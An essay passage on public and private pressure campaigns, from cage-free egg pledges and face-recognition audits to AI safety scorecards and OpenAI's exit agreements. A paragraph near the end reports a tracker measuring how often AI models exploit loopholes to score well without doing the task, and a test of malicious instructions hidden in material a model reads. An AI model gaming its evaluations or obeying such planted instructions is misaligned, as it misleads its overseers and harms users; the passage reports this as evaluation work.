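The 64% figure understates the drop in compliance because it includes older pledges, nearly all of which companies had kept. More than 1,000 pledges fell due in 2025. If about 1,200 had fallen due earlier, and companies had met 92% of those, they had met only about 30% of the 2025 ones. Chicken Watch counts a pledge as met only after a public announcement, so some companies may have complied without being counted. The count also gives a small café chain the same weight as a giant supermarket. A reader of the forum post *As of July 2025, 92% of cage-free egg commitments* suggested weighting companies by the number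 of hens or eggs involved, because a count of companies would overstate the campaign's success if the biggest buyers were the slowest to comply.

Earlier forecasts were about right. Animal Charity Evaluators' *What is the effect of cage-free corporate outreach on egg-laying hens' welfare?* cites one estimate that companies would keep 48% to 84% of their pledges, and another that put the probability of a pledge being kept at 60%.

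Companies have since broken or dropped some of the best-known commitments that campaigns won. Kroger missed its 2025 deadline, according to Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare*. The Humane League's *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (2026) lists Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods among the manufacturers that removed their policies, though Hershey and Campbell's kept their promises. Unilever, one of the earliest companies to promise to go cage-free, has said it will end that commitment worldwide, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026).

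The same article, a press release on behalf of animal advocates, compares what hotel groups report in different countries. IHG says that 99.2% of its American hotels met its egg policy in 2025, but none in Greater China did. Marriott's managed hotels spent 91% of their egg budget on cage-free eggs in the United States and 59% in Greater China. These differences could be because cage-free eggs are harder to buy in much of Asia, or because the threat of public protest is weaker there. Open Philanthropy notes that laws or customs in some countries rule out public protest against large companies.

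Even so, about 46% of American hens now live without cages, up from 6% in 2015. But one researcher estimated that the share would have to reach 75% by 2025 for companies to keep all their promises.

### Why campaigners praise a partial concession

In January 2011 the American drive-in chain Sonic announced a goal of buying 5% of its eggs from cage-free farms by 2015. The Humane Society wanted 100%, but it still sent someone to a shareholder meeting to thank the company, Shanker (2015) reported in Fortune. It also gave Dunkin' Donuts credit for every small step. Josh Balk, who negotiated for the Humane Society, said that this kept companies negotiating, and that they knew the group wanted them to go further.

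Being open about the final demand eases the fear, described by Baron and Diermeier, that demands will keep rising. Sonic could see from the start how far the Humane Society wanted it to go, so a later request for more would not have been a betrayal. Praise also supported the people inside a company who had argued for the change. Campaigners complimented companies on new policies through advertisements in grocery trade magazines, where competitors could also see them.

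A small concession is worth more to a campaign when it makes the next one easier to grant. Early pledges to buy 2% to 5% cage-free eggs, for example, led producers to build some cage-free housing, which made larger orders easier to fill later.

The Open Wing Alliance (2026) now applies the same approach to late pledges. In January 2026 it named nine restaurant companies, including Shake Shack and Krispy Kreme, as "Rotten Eggs" for missing their deadlines without reporting that they had finished. It gave honourable mentions to others, such as Yum! Brands, that had not finished but were reporting good progress. The next month it celebrated Lagardère Travel Retail for reaching 100% cage-free eggs worldwide, although the company had disclosed that 38% of its total in Asia came from credits, which pay for cage-free production elsewhere.

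Rewarding companies for honestly reporting incomplete work should reduce the temptation to "clam up" that Lyon and Maxwell described, but campaigners have not done this consistently. In October 2026, more than fifty advocates gathered in Bangkok to call on ten companies, including Marriott and IHG, to keep their promises in Asia. The evidence against the two hotel groups came from their own published figures. A hotel group that published nothing would have been harder to criticise in such detail.

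### What shareholders win in private

Shareholders can also ask privately and escalate later, since in the United States they can put a proposal to a vote of all the company's investors. Carleton, Nelson and Weisbach (1998), in *The Influence of Institutions on Corporate Governance through Private Negotiations*, studied letters between TIAA-CREF, a large American pension fund, and 45 companies it contacted between 1992 and 1996 about how they were run. The fund reached an agreement in more than 95% of cases, and in over 70% it did so before shareholders voted on its proposal. The researchers independently confirmed that at least 87% of the companies had acted on what they agreed.

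*Active Ownership* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2015) reports a much lower success rate from a much larger sample. It covers 2,152 attempts by one large investor to change practices at 613 American companies between 1999 and 2009. The investor succeeded in 18% of them. It did better on corporate governance (24%) than on environmental and social matters (13%), where it also had to contact companies more often. Successful attempts took nearly a year and a half on average.

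The choice of targets and the difficulty of the demands probably account for much of the gap between 87% and 24%. TIAA-CREF picked a small number of companies, asked only about governance, and could resort to a shareholder vote. The studies also defined success differently. Carleton and colleagues counted agreements, while Karakaş and colleagues counted a success only when the company made the change, but the gap seems too big for this difference alone to explain. Neither figure is therefore a reliable estimate of how often private talks succeed in general.

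Karakaş and colleagues found that companies were more likely to agree when they had a reputation to protect, when they had the capacity to change, and when investors joined forces. All three factors mattered more for environmental and social demands. In *Coordinated Engagements*, Dimson and Karakaş (2026) found that investors with more at stake in the target were more likely to lead an alliance, as Olson's theory would predict. Alliances succeeded more often when the leader was well informed and had a credible reputation.

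Persistent investors also succeed more often. The asset manager Mirova summarises research in which a single letter, call or meeting succeeded about 1% of the time, and sustained contact nearly 45%. Investors may have kept talking mainly to companies that showed interest, so persistence probably explains only part of the difference.

These investors often asked for changes that turned out to suit the company. In the year after the first contact, the shares of companies that agreed returned 7.1 percentage points more than those of companies of similar size, while the shares of companies that refused showed no reaction. Perhaps the changes were profitable, or perhaps thriving companies found it easier to agree. Either way, the figures are a poor guide to demands that would require a company to give up a large part of its business.

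### Twenty political prisoners

Food companies gave way because they feared what customers would think. Publicity may have worked quite differently in a 2015 US government campaign to free twenty women whom foreign governments had imprisoned for political reasons. Myrick and Weinstein (2022), in *Making Sense of Human Rights Diplomacy*, found that these women were released at higher rates than both the other women the State Department had considered for the campaign and women imprisoned in the same countries at the same time. They judged the campaign highly effective.

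The longer list is the more useful comparison because officials had thought those women's cases suitable too. The comparison is still imperfect, since officials may have chosen the final twenty partly because they expected some governments to release them anyway.

Myrick and Weinstein then looked for the reason and found that the publicity had broken a deadlock inside the US government. Officials who cared about the prisoners had been competing with colleagues who had other business with the same countries. Those officials could use the attention from the campaign to get the women's cases onto the agenda, and American diplomats then negotiated in private, sometimes offering specific inducements for a prisoner's release. In interviews with US officials and an analysis of media coverage, Myrick and Weinstein found little evidence that the publicity had embarrassed the foreign governments or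 led other people abroad to put pressure on them.

The campaign was public, but on this account the women went free largely because of private bargaining. A researcher who saw only the posters and their release would have credited public shaming.

Timing may matter as well. The World's *Protest projections part II* (2022) describes research by the political scientist Jamie Gruffydd-Jones, who compared Chinese political prisoners between 1994 and 2017 by how much attention they had received from human rights groups, international media and the State Department. Attention from abroad helped prisoners get out before the end of their sentences, but only if it came early. The writer Liu Xiaobo won the Nobel Peace Prize in prison and died in custody. Early attention may work better because a government finds it harder to back down after it has publicly committed itself to a case, much as a company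 does in the cost model.

### Would the method work on AI companies?

Supporters of copying the egg campaigns can point out that few companies build frontier AI. Open Philanthropy reports that scattered industries, such as the Indian egg trade, are hard to campaign against because no single win changes much. In France, one pledge was enough to persuade the other leading retailers. The AI companies are well known, and some of their employees already want more caution. If publicity can give sympathetic officials in Washington more influence, it might do the same for a company's safety staff when they ask for more time to test a model.

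Campaigners also lose little by asking privately first, and talks that go badly need not ruin relations. Carrefour's executives now joke with Ross about their tense first meeting, and the company has since approached the alliance about quail eggs without being asked. But this account comes from the campaigners and their funder, and companies that still resent the campaigns may give a different one.

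Sceptics can reply that the small number of AI companies is a disadvantage. When Hershey switched to cage-free eggs, hens benefited whatever Land O'Lakes did, but if four AI companies slow down, a fifth may build the dangerous system anyway. Campaigners would need every company to agree, including the one least worried about its reputation. They would also have few chances to practise. The egg campaigners had won hundreds of smaller fights before most of their deadlines arrived, and each win made the next threat more believable.

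The demands differ even more than the industries do. A supermarket that gives up eggs from caged hens can sell cage-free ones instead. A company that agrees not to train a more powerful model has no close substitute to offer customers who wanted it, and its rivals may have one. Publicity damaging enough to change what eggs are sold could still cost an AI company far less than a pause would. This objection is much weaker for modest demands, such as publishing a safety report or letting outsiders test a model, because the company still has a product to sell.

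Modest demands still have to be clear. The Better Chicken Commitment is a complicated demand for more space, better housing, less painful slaughter, slower-growing breeds and outside checks on all of this. Companies had fulfilled 6% of the pledges due by 2025, compared with 64% for eggs, and three-quarters had not publicly reported any progress. Complexity is only one of the reasons, since the chicken campaign is younger and slower-growing birds are expensive. Dutch producers have met an even stricter standard across their whole industry, apparently because the entire supply chain cooperated. Still, a buyer can write "no cages" into a contract and an inspector can check for them, whereas a demand for "adequate safety testing" lets the company decide what is adequate.

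The other difficulty is that pledges can take years to fulfil. Leading American restaurants and convenience stores took six and a half years on average to fulfil their egg pledges, and many companies gave themselves a decade. An AI company that promised safeguards on that schedule would release many generations of models before anyone could say it had broken its promise. Campaigners who use this method would do better to ask for one specific step before the next release, with a result outsiders can check, as when independent auditors test a product and publish the error rate.

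## Naming companies that fall short: face-recognition audits and Google's late model card

The researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran an audit of this kind in 2017. They tested software that Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (under the brand name Face++) sold to other developers for guessing from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. For *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), they collected portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, sorted them by gender and skin tone, and counted each product's mistakes. All three products did worst on darker-skinned women, misjudging between 20.8% and 34.7% of them, while none misjudged more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. A buyer could not have seen this gap from Microsoft's overall accuracy of 93.7%.

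### A warning before the headlines

On December 19, 2017, the auditors sent the three companies their paper with the company names left out. The New York Times reported the results, with names, on February 9, 2018, and the auditors presented them at a conference two weeks later. Computer security researchers have a similar custom of telling a manufacturer about a flaw before telling the public. IBM released a new version 66 days after the auditors sent the paper, so Buolamwini could present its improved results along with the bad ones. Microsoft took 189 days and Face++ took 190.

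The auditors meant to publish no matter how the companies responded, so their warning was not an offer to negotiate. In the cost model, a company has no reason to yield to campaigners who will attack either way. Here, though, the companies still had a reason to act early, because one with a repair ready would look much better on the day of publication than one without.

### The retest

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 with the same photographs. It added Amazon and the small face-recognition company Kairos, neither of which *Gender Shades* had named. The table shows the share of darker-skinned women that each product misjudged.

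| Company | Named in *Gender Shades* | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

Raji and Buolamwini concluded, with good reason, that the audit had prompted the three companies to act. IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates, and all three products improved most for the group the audit had highlighted.

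The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence. Nobody had run the test on their products in 2017, so they might have improved just as quickly from a worse start. The researchers also picked the two companies deliberately, Amazon after learning that it was promoting its software to police, and Kairos because its founder had responded publicly to *Gender Shades*. Kairos therefore knew about the audit, and if it improved its product as a result, the comparison understates the audit's effect. Although the auditors had named IBM and not Kairos, IBM did only slightly better.

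A company could also have improved its score without fixing the wider problem. The auditors had not shared their set of photographs, but the published paper gave enough information for a company to assemble the same set and tune its software to it. IBM ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of what Raji and Buolamwini found, but it counted only results with a confidence score above 99%. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology later tested 189 face-recognition algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

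Fixing the software also gave the companies better products to sell, since overall error rates fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points. Civil rights groups and some Amazon shareholders wanted much more, including an end to sales of the technology to police. Being named in an audit had been enough to make the companies fix their software, but they gave up customers only under far greater pressure. Amazon resisted until June 2020, when it paused police use for at least a year during nationwide protests for racial equality. Microsoft said it would not sell to police until Congress passed a law, and IBM left the market.

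Interviews with people inside companies help to explain why naming works. For *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) interviewed 16 practitioners from 13 companies, all of whom described fear of bad press as a major motive. Several had found lists of other companies' failures useful for persuading colleagues, so an audit can influence companies it does not name. But one interviewee's employer, a social media company, was so afraid of criticism that it kept its work on responsible AI quiet, as Lyon and Maxwell's model of greenwash would predict. The researchers recruited their small sample partly through their own contacts, so the interviews are better evidence that these effects can occur than of how common they are.

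### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Seoul promise

Buolamwini and Gebru could test a product themselves. Campaigners against Google in 2025 were complaining about a missing document, which only Google could supply.

In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, Google and other AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to Fortune's (2025) summary, Google promised to publicly disclose its models' capabilities, limitations, and suitable and unsuitable uses, and to be open about its risk assessments and their results. Developers usually put such information in a model card, a document published with a new model.

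Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without a model card, while advertising that it beat rival systems by "meaningful margins". On April 2 a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a safety report and model cards were "forthcoming". Google published a model card about a month after the release, and PauseAI called it "barebones".

That June, PauseAI's supporters held a mock trial outside Google DeepMind's London office. According to the news report *Protesters accuse Google of breaking its promises on AI safety*, they argued that if Google got away with breaking its word, every other lab would learn that safety promises did not matter. This worry is serious in an assurance game, where one visible breach could make every company less confident that the others will hold back.

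PauseAI, however, had trouble stating exactly what Google had promised. In an early version of its protest invitation, PauseAI wrote that Google had pledged to test its models with independent evaluators before release. PauseAI (2025) later wrote that Google had said only that it would consider such evaluators' results "as appropriate". Releasing a model without outside testing would have broken the pledge as first described, but under the later wording Google could reply that it had not thought outside testing appropriate. The complaint about the missing report was stronger, because Google had promised to be open about its own risk assessments whether or not outsiders took part.

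On August 29, PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive. Sixty British lawmakers from several parties signed it, including the former defence secretary Des Browne. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reported that the signatories accused the company of violating its commitments. PauseAI UK's members had gathered support by emailing their MPs, according to the forum post *60 U.K. lawmakers accuse Google of breaking AI safety pledge*. Google has more reason to respond to lawmakers, who can regulate it, than to a few dozen protesters, who can do it little commercial harm.

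The letter's demands were more specific than the promise. MLex's *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers* (2025) reports that the letter called on Google to clarify its commitments on releasing models and on working with government testers, and to publish a specific timeline for the safety reports on all its future models. A timeline would have let anyone check whether the next report was late. Google conceded nothing in public, and a spokesperson told TIME that the company was "fulfilling our public commitments", including those it had made in Seoul.

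### What changed at Google, and why

Google published the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card before the protest and the letter, so neither can have caused it. Reporters' questions may have led Google to publish it sooner, but the company had said within eight days of the model's release that a card was coming, and it might have published one on the same date if nobody had asked.

TIME had established that Google did not give the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months after the letter, Google gave the institute early access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. PauseAI UK points out this sequence in *One year of PauseAI UK* (2026) but does not say that the letter caused the change.

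The sequence fits the campaign's account, but Google may already have been negotiating with the institute, or may have thought that a more powerful model needed more testing. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right from one model before the letter and one after. IBM and Microsoft had at least mentioned *Gender Shades* when they updated their software. Google maintained that it had done nothing wrong, so it had no reason to credit its critics with a change.

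A company that the letter had swayed would behave the same way if it did not want to be seen giving in. Google could avoid most of the embarrassment by letting government testers in while denying that it had broken a promise. Campaigners who care about the result should welcome this kind of concession, but they will struggle to prove to donors that they won it.

The evidence for the letter's effect on Parliament is better. Several signatories later spoke in a December 2025 debate on AI safety that PauseAI UK had proposed, and the group drafted some of the speeches. This account comes from the campaigners, and speeches are far from legislation, but the steps from emails to signatures to speeches are much easier to trace than what happened inside Google.

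The best comparison for Google's later reporting comes from the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 pause letter, whose expert panel grades AI companies about twice a year. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Google DeepMind's grade for sharing information rose from C to B-, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's both slipped. The panel still thought Google's model cards gave less detail than Anthropic's and OpenAI's, and noted that Google had no formal audit of its safety tests. Because the grade covers ten things, from reporting incidents to lobbying, its rise does not show that Google's model cards got better or arrived sooner.

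### Sixteen companies and eight promises

A campaign against one company can seem arbitrary, and the company can reply that others behaved worse. Scoring many companies on the same questions answers that complaint and may also start a competition among them. *Gender Shades* named three rivals partly to start such a competition.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that made safety promises to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. The promises included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and reporting their limitations. The researchers divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched what each company had published up to December 31, 2024. A company got a point only if its own documents showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers scored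 every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

| Company | Share of points |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% |
| Google | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 73.3% |
| Amazon, Meta | 66.7% |
| IBM | 53.3% |
| Adobe, Nvidia, Salesforce | 50.0% |
| Cohere | 43.3% |
| Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 36.7% |
| Apple | 13.3% |

(The paper's text gives Adobe 36.7%, but the averages it reports are consistent only with a score of 50.0%.) The top six were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for companies that build advanced models. Google's high score is based on evidence from before it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a high score did not guarantee that the company's next report would be on time.

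The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. They averaged 17%, and 11 of them scored zero. Some of those 11 build few models of their own, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences to thieves, so a zero does not show that a company leaves its models unprotected. Secrecy is harder to justify in the next-lowest area, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, where the average was 34.4%, because a reward is useless if outsiders do not know about it.

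High scores can also mislead. The average for labelling AI-generated sound and images was 92.2%, largely because companies that made no such products got full marks. Meta got its point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child abuse. Wang, Huang and colleagues gave credit for a helpful step even when a company's other conduct conflicted with it, because the promise to protect children was too vague for a stricter test. They recommend that governments ask for precise promises and require companies to publish evidence of keeping them. The companies had promised public reports in only one of the eight areas.

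### The AI Safety Index

In a summary of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute says that it hopes to offset commercial incentives by "creating reputational pressure". For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, and seven experts graded nine companies. The staff relied mainly on public documents but also sent each company a questionnaire. The experts decided for themselves how much each indicator should count, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale where 4 is an A and 0 is an F.

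| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 |

The earlier figures come from the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). Only Meta's score went up. If reputational pressure were making these companies safer, we would expect more of them to have improved. But between the two editions the institute added two indicators, on serious incidents and military use, and a new expert joined the panel, so some companies may have been judged more strictly without behaving any worse. Their safety practices might also have declined further without the index.

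The panel's comments are more worrying than the small changes in the averages. According to the full report, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to stop on their own if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable. All four made these changes while the institute and others were publicly scoring them.

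A company that dislikes its grade can also question the graders' impartiality. The institute campaigns for a slowdown, and one of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be controlled. One of the seven experts, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which lobbies for AI laws. The institute says that it chose experts without conflicts of interest. It publishes its evidence so critics can check the reasoning, but it keeps each expert's grades confidential.

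### Better conduct or better paperwork?

A company that tests its models carefully but publishes nothing scores zero for that work under the White House study's rules, but it can earn full marks by writing the work up. A company that does no testing also scores zero, but it would have to start testing, or mislead people, to earn the same marks. The scoring also gives companies no reason to hide partial efforts, because publishing nothing never scores better than publishing an incomplete report.

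Safety documents can be worth having, and the campaign against Google was about a late one. A detailed safety report is hard to write without running the tests, and once it is public, outsiders can look for mistakes and employees can point out what is missing. The problem is companies getting credit for documents that promise something nobody can check, or still getting it after the promise has weakened.

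This seems to have happened in the AI Safety Index. One expert wrote that Anthropic's retreat from its pledge to pause had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet the grade for Anthropic's safety framework, which had contained the pledge, rose from C+ to B- between the two editions. Meta had backed away from a similar pledge, and its grade rose from D+ to C-. The experts praised Anthropic's framework for its detailed definitions and its provisions for outside review, which may well be real improvements. But a company could reasonably conclude that a longer, clearer document will more than make up for a weaker promise. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have no published safety frameworks, got a little credit in that category for signing general commitments.

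On its website, the Future of Life Institute tells companies how to raise their scores "with relatively modest effort". Some suggestions call for documents, such as a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy, while others would change who has power inside the company. For example, the institute wants OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding its internal safety advisers. Executives who care only about the score would start with the documents. They could also raise it slightly by returning the institute's questionnaire, since responding is one of the 37 indicators. Five of the nine companies responded in 2026, but xAI, which had answered earlier questionnaires, did not.

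Companies may not care enough about good scores to publish even basic documentation. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, measures how much developers disclose. Its average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). Part of the fall came from new criteria and newly included companies, such as xAI, which scored 14. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that leading labs were disclosing less, and that independent tests did not always confirm what developers reported.

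The closest successors to *Gender Shades* test the models themselves. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker of model behavior launched by the AI safety company Gray Swan. One test measures how often a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8% of the time, compared with 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. On another test, in which attackers hide malicious instructions in material that the model reads, two other Google models did best. A single overall grade for each company would hide that difference, but engineers can use separate error rates to see what to fix.

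Such tests also have weaknesses. Developers can train models to pass them, just as a face-recognition company could have tuned its software to the parliamentary portraits. The tester may also have commercial ties to the companies it tests. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but it developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models were among the worst performers.

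A test of a finished model also cannot show how its developer makes decisions. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies say about themselves, and that poor disclosure is hard to tell apart from poor practice. It depends on journalists and employees for much of its other information. For example, Meta's written whistleblowing policy got reasonable marks, but the experts lowered Meta's grade because the company was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement (a contract that forbids someone to criticise it), which nobody could have learned from the policy.

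## OpenAI's exit agreements: what secrecy prevented and disclosure changed

Departing OpenAI employees who signed a non-disparagement agreement also promised to keep its terms secret. The company had asked departing staff to sign these lifelong agreements since at least 2017, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong. The practice became public only in May 2024, when the news site Vox obtained hundreds of pages of company documents. Some of them show what departing employees tried in private and how OpenAI responded.

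### The terms

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, a stake in the company that "vests", or becomes theirs to keep, over time. The exit papers from OpenAI (2024) opened with a letter giving people with vested equity 60 days to sign a release "in order to retain such Units". To keep equity that most people would have thought was already theirs, employees had to give up nearly all legal claims against OpenAI and promise not to make disparaging statements "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation".

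Employees also had to keep the terms confidential "now and forever". They could tell a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family, but the employee was liable if a relative talked. OpenAI could claim damages and take back the equity if there was a breach.

The release did let people give information to government agencies, and it preserved any right to act together with colleagues that US labour law does not let people sign away. Few people could have worked out what these exceptions covered without a lawyer, and OpenAI did not always give them time to find one.

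### What people tried in private

In two cases Vox reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven days. One employee asked for another week and was told that the release "requires your signature within 7 days". Another asked for two more weeks, and a company representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity".

Most people signed the exit agreement. One man refused the first version and went to a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his equity, but warned that he could not take part in future tender offers, which are occasional chances to sell shares in a private company. Equity he could never sell would have been worth almost nothing to him.

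Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had joined in 2022, left in 2024 without signing the release. In a LessWrong discussion started by a user called simeon_c, he explained that he wanted to stay free to criticise the company. He guessed that the equity made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* puts the equity at about $2 million. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement from when he was hired, but not by the release's secrecy clause, so he could tell people the consequences of refusing to sign.

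### Why each person faced the company alone

Suppose an employee has $2 million of vested equity and would give up $100,000 to stay free to criticise OpenAI. Refusing to sign then makes sense only if the chance of losing the equity is below 5%. An employee who expects to be the only one refusing might put that chance at 50%, an expected loss of $1 million. If the employee knew that a hundred colleagues were refusing too, they might put it at 1%, an expected loss of $20,000, because OpenAI could hardly take equity from that many people without a scandal.

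These probabilities are invented, but they show why departing staff were in something like an assurance game, in which refusing is safe if enough others refuse. The secrecy clause made it very hard to find out whether anyone else would. It also hid how OpenAI had treated people who refused. OpenAI later said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, even when people did not sign. If so, the threat was much weaker than it looked, but someone with a week to decide had no good way of knowing that.

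A court case might have settled the matter for everyone, but whoever brought it would have paid for a benefit the others shared. One former employee signed and later received legal advice that the whole agreement was probably unenforceable. LessWrong users discussed paying for a lawsuit, and simeon_c suggested that AI safety funders reimburse part of Kokotajlo's loss so that others would also refuse to sign. The reimbursement would have been the kind of selective incentive Olson thought large groups need to act collectively.

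*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed the agreements, and pointed out that their silence could easily be mistaken for a lack of serious complaints. The agreements may not explain all of that silence. The former employee who had taken legal advice did not remember worrying about the financial penalties, and had assumed that the clause did not cover reasonable criticism. In this person's experience, ordinary confidentiality agreements mattered more, as did the informal ways an AI company can make life harder for its critics and their colleagues.

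### Six days in May

Kelsey Piper described the agreement in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, published in Vox on May 17, 2024. After publication, OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Piper's sources understood this as a change of policy. When Piper asked whether it was, a spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality."

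On Saturday Sam Altman apologised on X, said he had not known about the provision, and invited former employees worried about their agreements to contact him. That offer would still have left each of them dealing with the company alone.

The following Wednesday, Vox published the documents. Altman had signed the papers that set up the company holding OpenAI's equity and gave it wide powers to cancel former employees' equity. His signature made his apology harder to accept, though it does not prove that he had read those clauses. The same day, he and two other executives answered questions about the agreements at a regular staff meeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024).

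On May 23, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. CNBC reported that OpenAI would no longer enforce the non-disparagement terms and would remove them from its standard exit papers. If OpenAI keeps its word, Kokotajlo will not lose the equity he thought he was giving up.

OpenAI's leaders said that they were already fixing the problem. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the team had caught it about a month earlier, although he acknowledged that the provision dated from 2019. Publicity may therefore only have sped up the new paperwork for future leavers. But that paperwork would not have helped the hundreds who had already signed. OpenAI announced a general release only after its staff and the public had seen the documents, so public pressure was probably the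 main reason for the release.

### A cheap concession

OpenAI lost very little by refusing departing employees one at a time in private. It had much more to lose once the refusals were public, mainly because of the people who still worked there. They held the same kind of equity and had just learned that the company could threaten to take it away. At the staff meeting, they could also see that their colleagues had the same worry. These employees included researchers, who would be harder for OpenAI to replace than a protester's goodwill.

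By contrast, having to back down in public made the concession only a little harder for OpenAI. Altman wrote that he was "genuinely embarrassed", but the company could present the change as a return to its own values, and hardly anyone was defending the old terms.

OpenAI could also do what people asked without delaying a model or spending more on testing, and the confidentiality agreements that employees had signed when they joined still protected its trade secrets. It did give up a way of discouraging criticism. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 twelve former employees accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit roots and asked a federal judge for permission to weigh in on Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. The judge turned them down, but a joint public attack like this would have been much riskier under the old terms.

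OpenAI could also act without waiting for its rivals because ending the threats against former staff, unlike a pause, gave competitors no advantage. Threatening vested equity was unusual even in Silicon Valley, so the change probably made the company easier to work for.

Compliance was fairly easy to check, since hundreds of people had received the papers and would know whether OpenAI had released them. But by May 30 only five had said publicly that it had. One explained that he had asked the company's permission first, because the secrecy clause still seemed to bar him from saying so.

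The LessWrong post asked everyone who was free to speak to say so, which would make silence from the rest stronger evidence that they were bound by an exit agreement. Secrecy can also cast suspicion on the wrong people. Three of those the post first named as possibly bound reported that they had never signed one.

Piper replied under the post that OpenAI had released people widely. Around half a dozen former employees Piper had interviewed before the announcement had all since confirmed their release, as had many others. People who left before 2019 sometimes had to ask to be released. OpenAI had also made an exception for agreements that bound both sides, which Piper believed covered co-founder Ilya Sutskever and probably the leaders of Anthropic, several of whom had come from OpenAI.

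### The "Right to Warn" letter

On June 4, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Eleven of them had worked at OpenAI or still did. Seven, including Kokotajlo, gave their names, and six signed anonymously. Of the five who still worked at an AI company, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind used his name and the four at OpenAI did not. People who signed anonymously could show colleagues that others shared their concerns without exposing themselves, though readers had to trust the organisers that the signatories were real. The prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

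The signatories argued that AI companies know far more about the risks of their systems than they have to tell anyone. Employees could fill the gap, but ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal acts, and much of what worried the signatories was legal. They asked companies to:

- neither ban criticism about risks nor punish it by interfering with vested equity
- set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation
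- let staff raise such concerns in public too, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI had largely met the first demand twelve days earlier. The last demand is much harder to meet, because a company would have to accept some leaks of its own secrets. The signatories softened it by agreeing that staff should first try a proper anonymous channel once one existed, which gave companies a reason to build one.

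Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found the accusations thin. Kokotajlo's one specific complaint in the accompanying press coverage was that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer noted that confidentiality agreements might explain why the signatories said so little. That is plausible, and such agreements also make this kind of letter hard for outsiders to evaluate.

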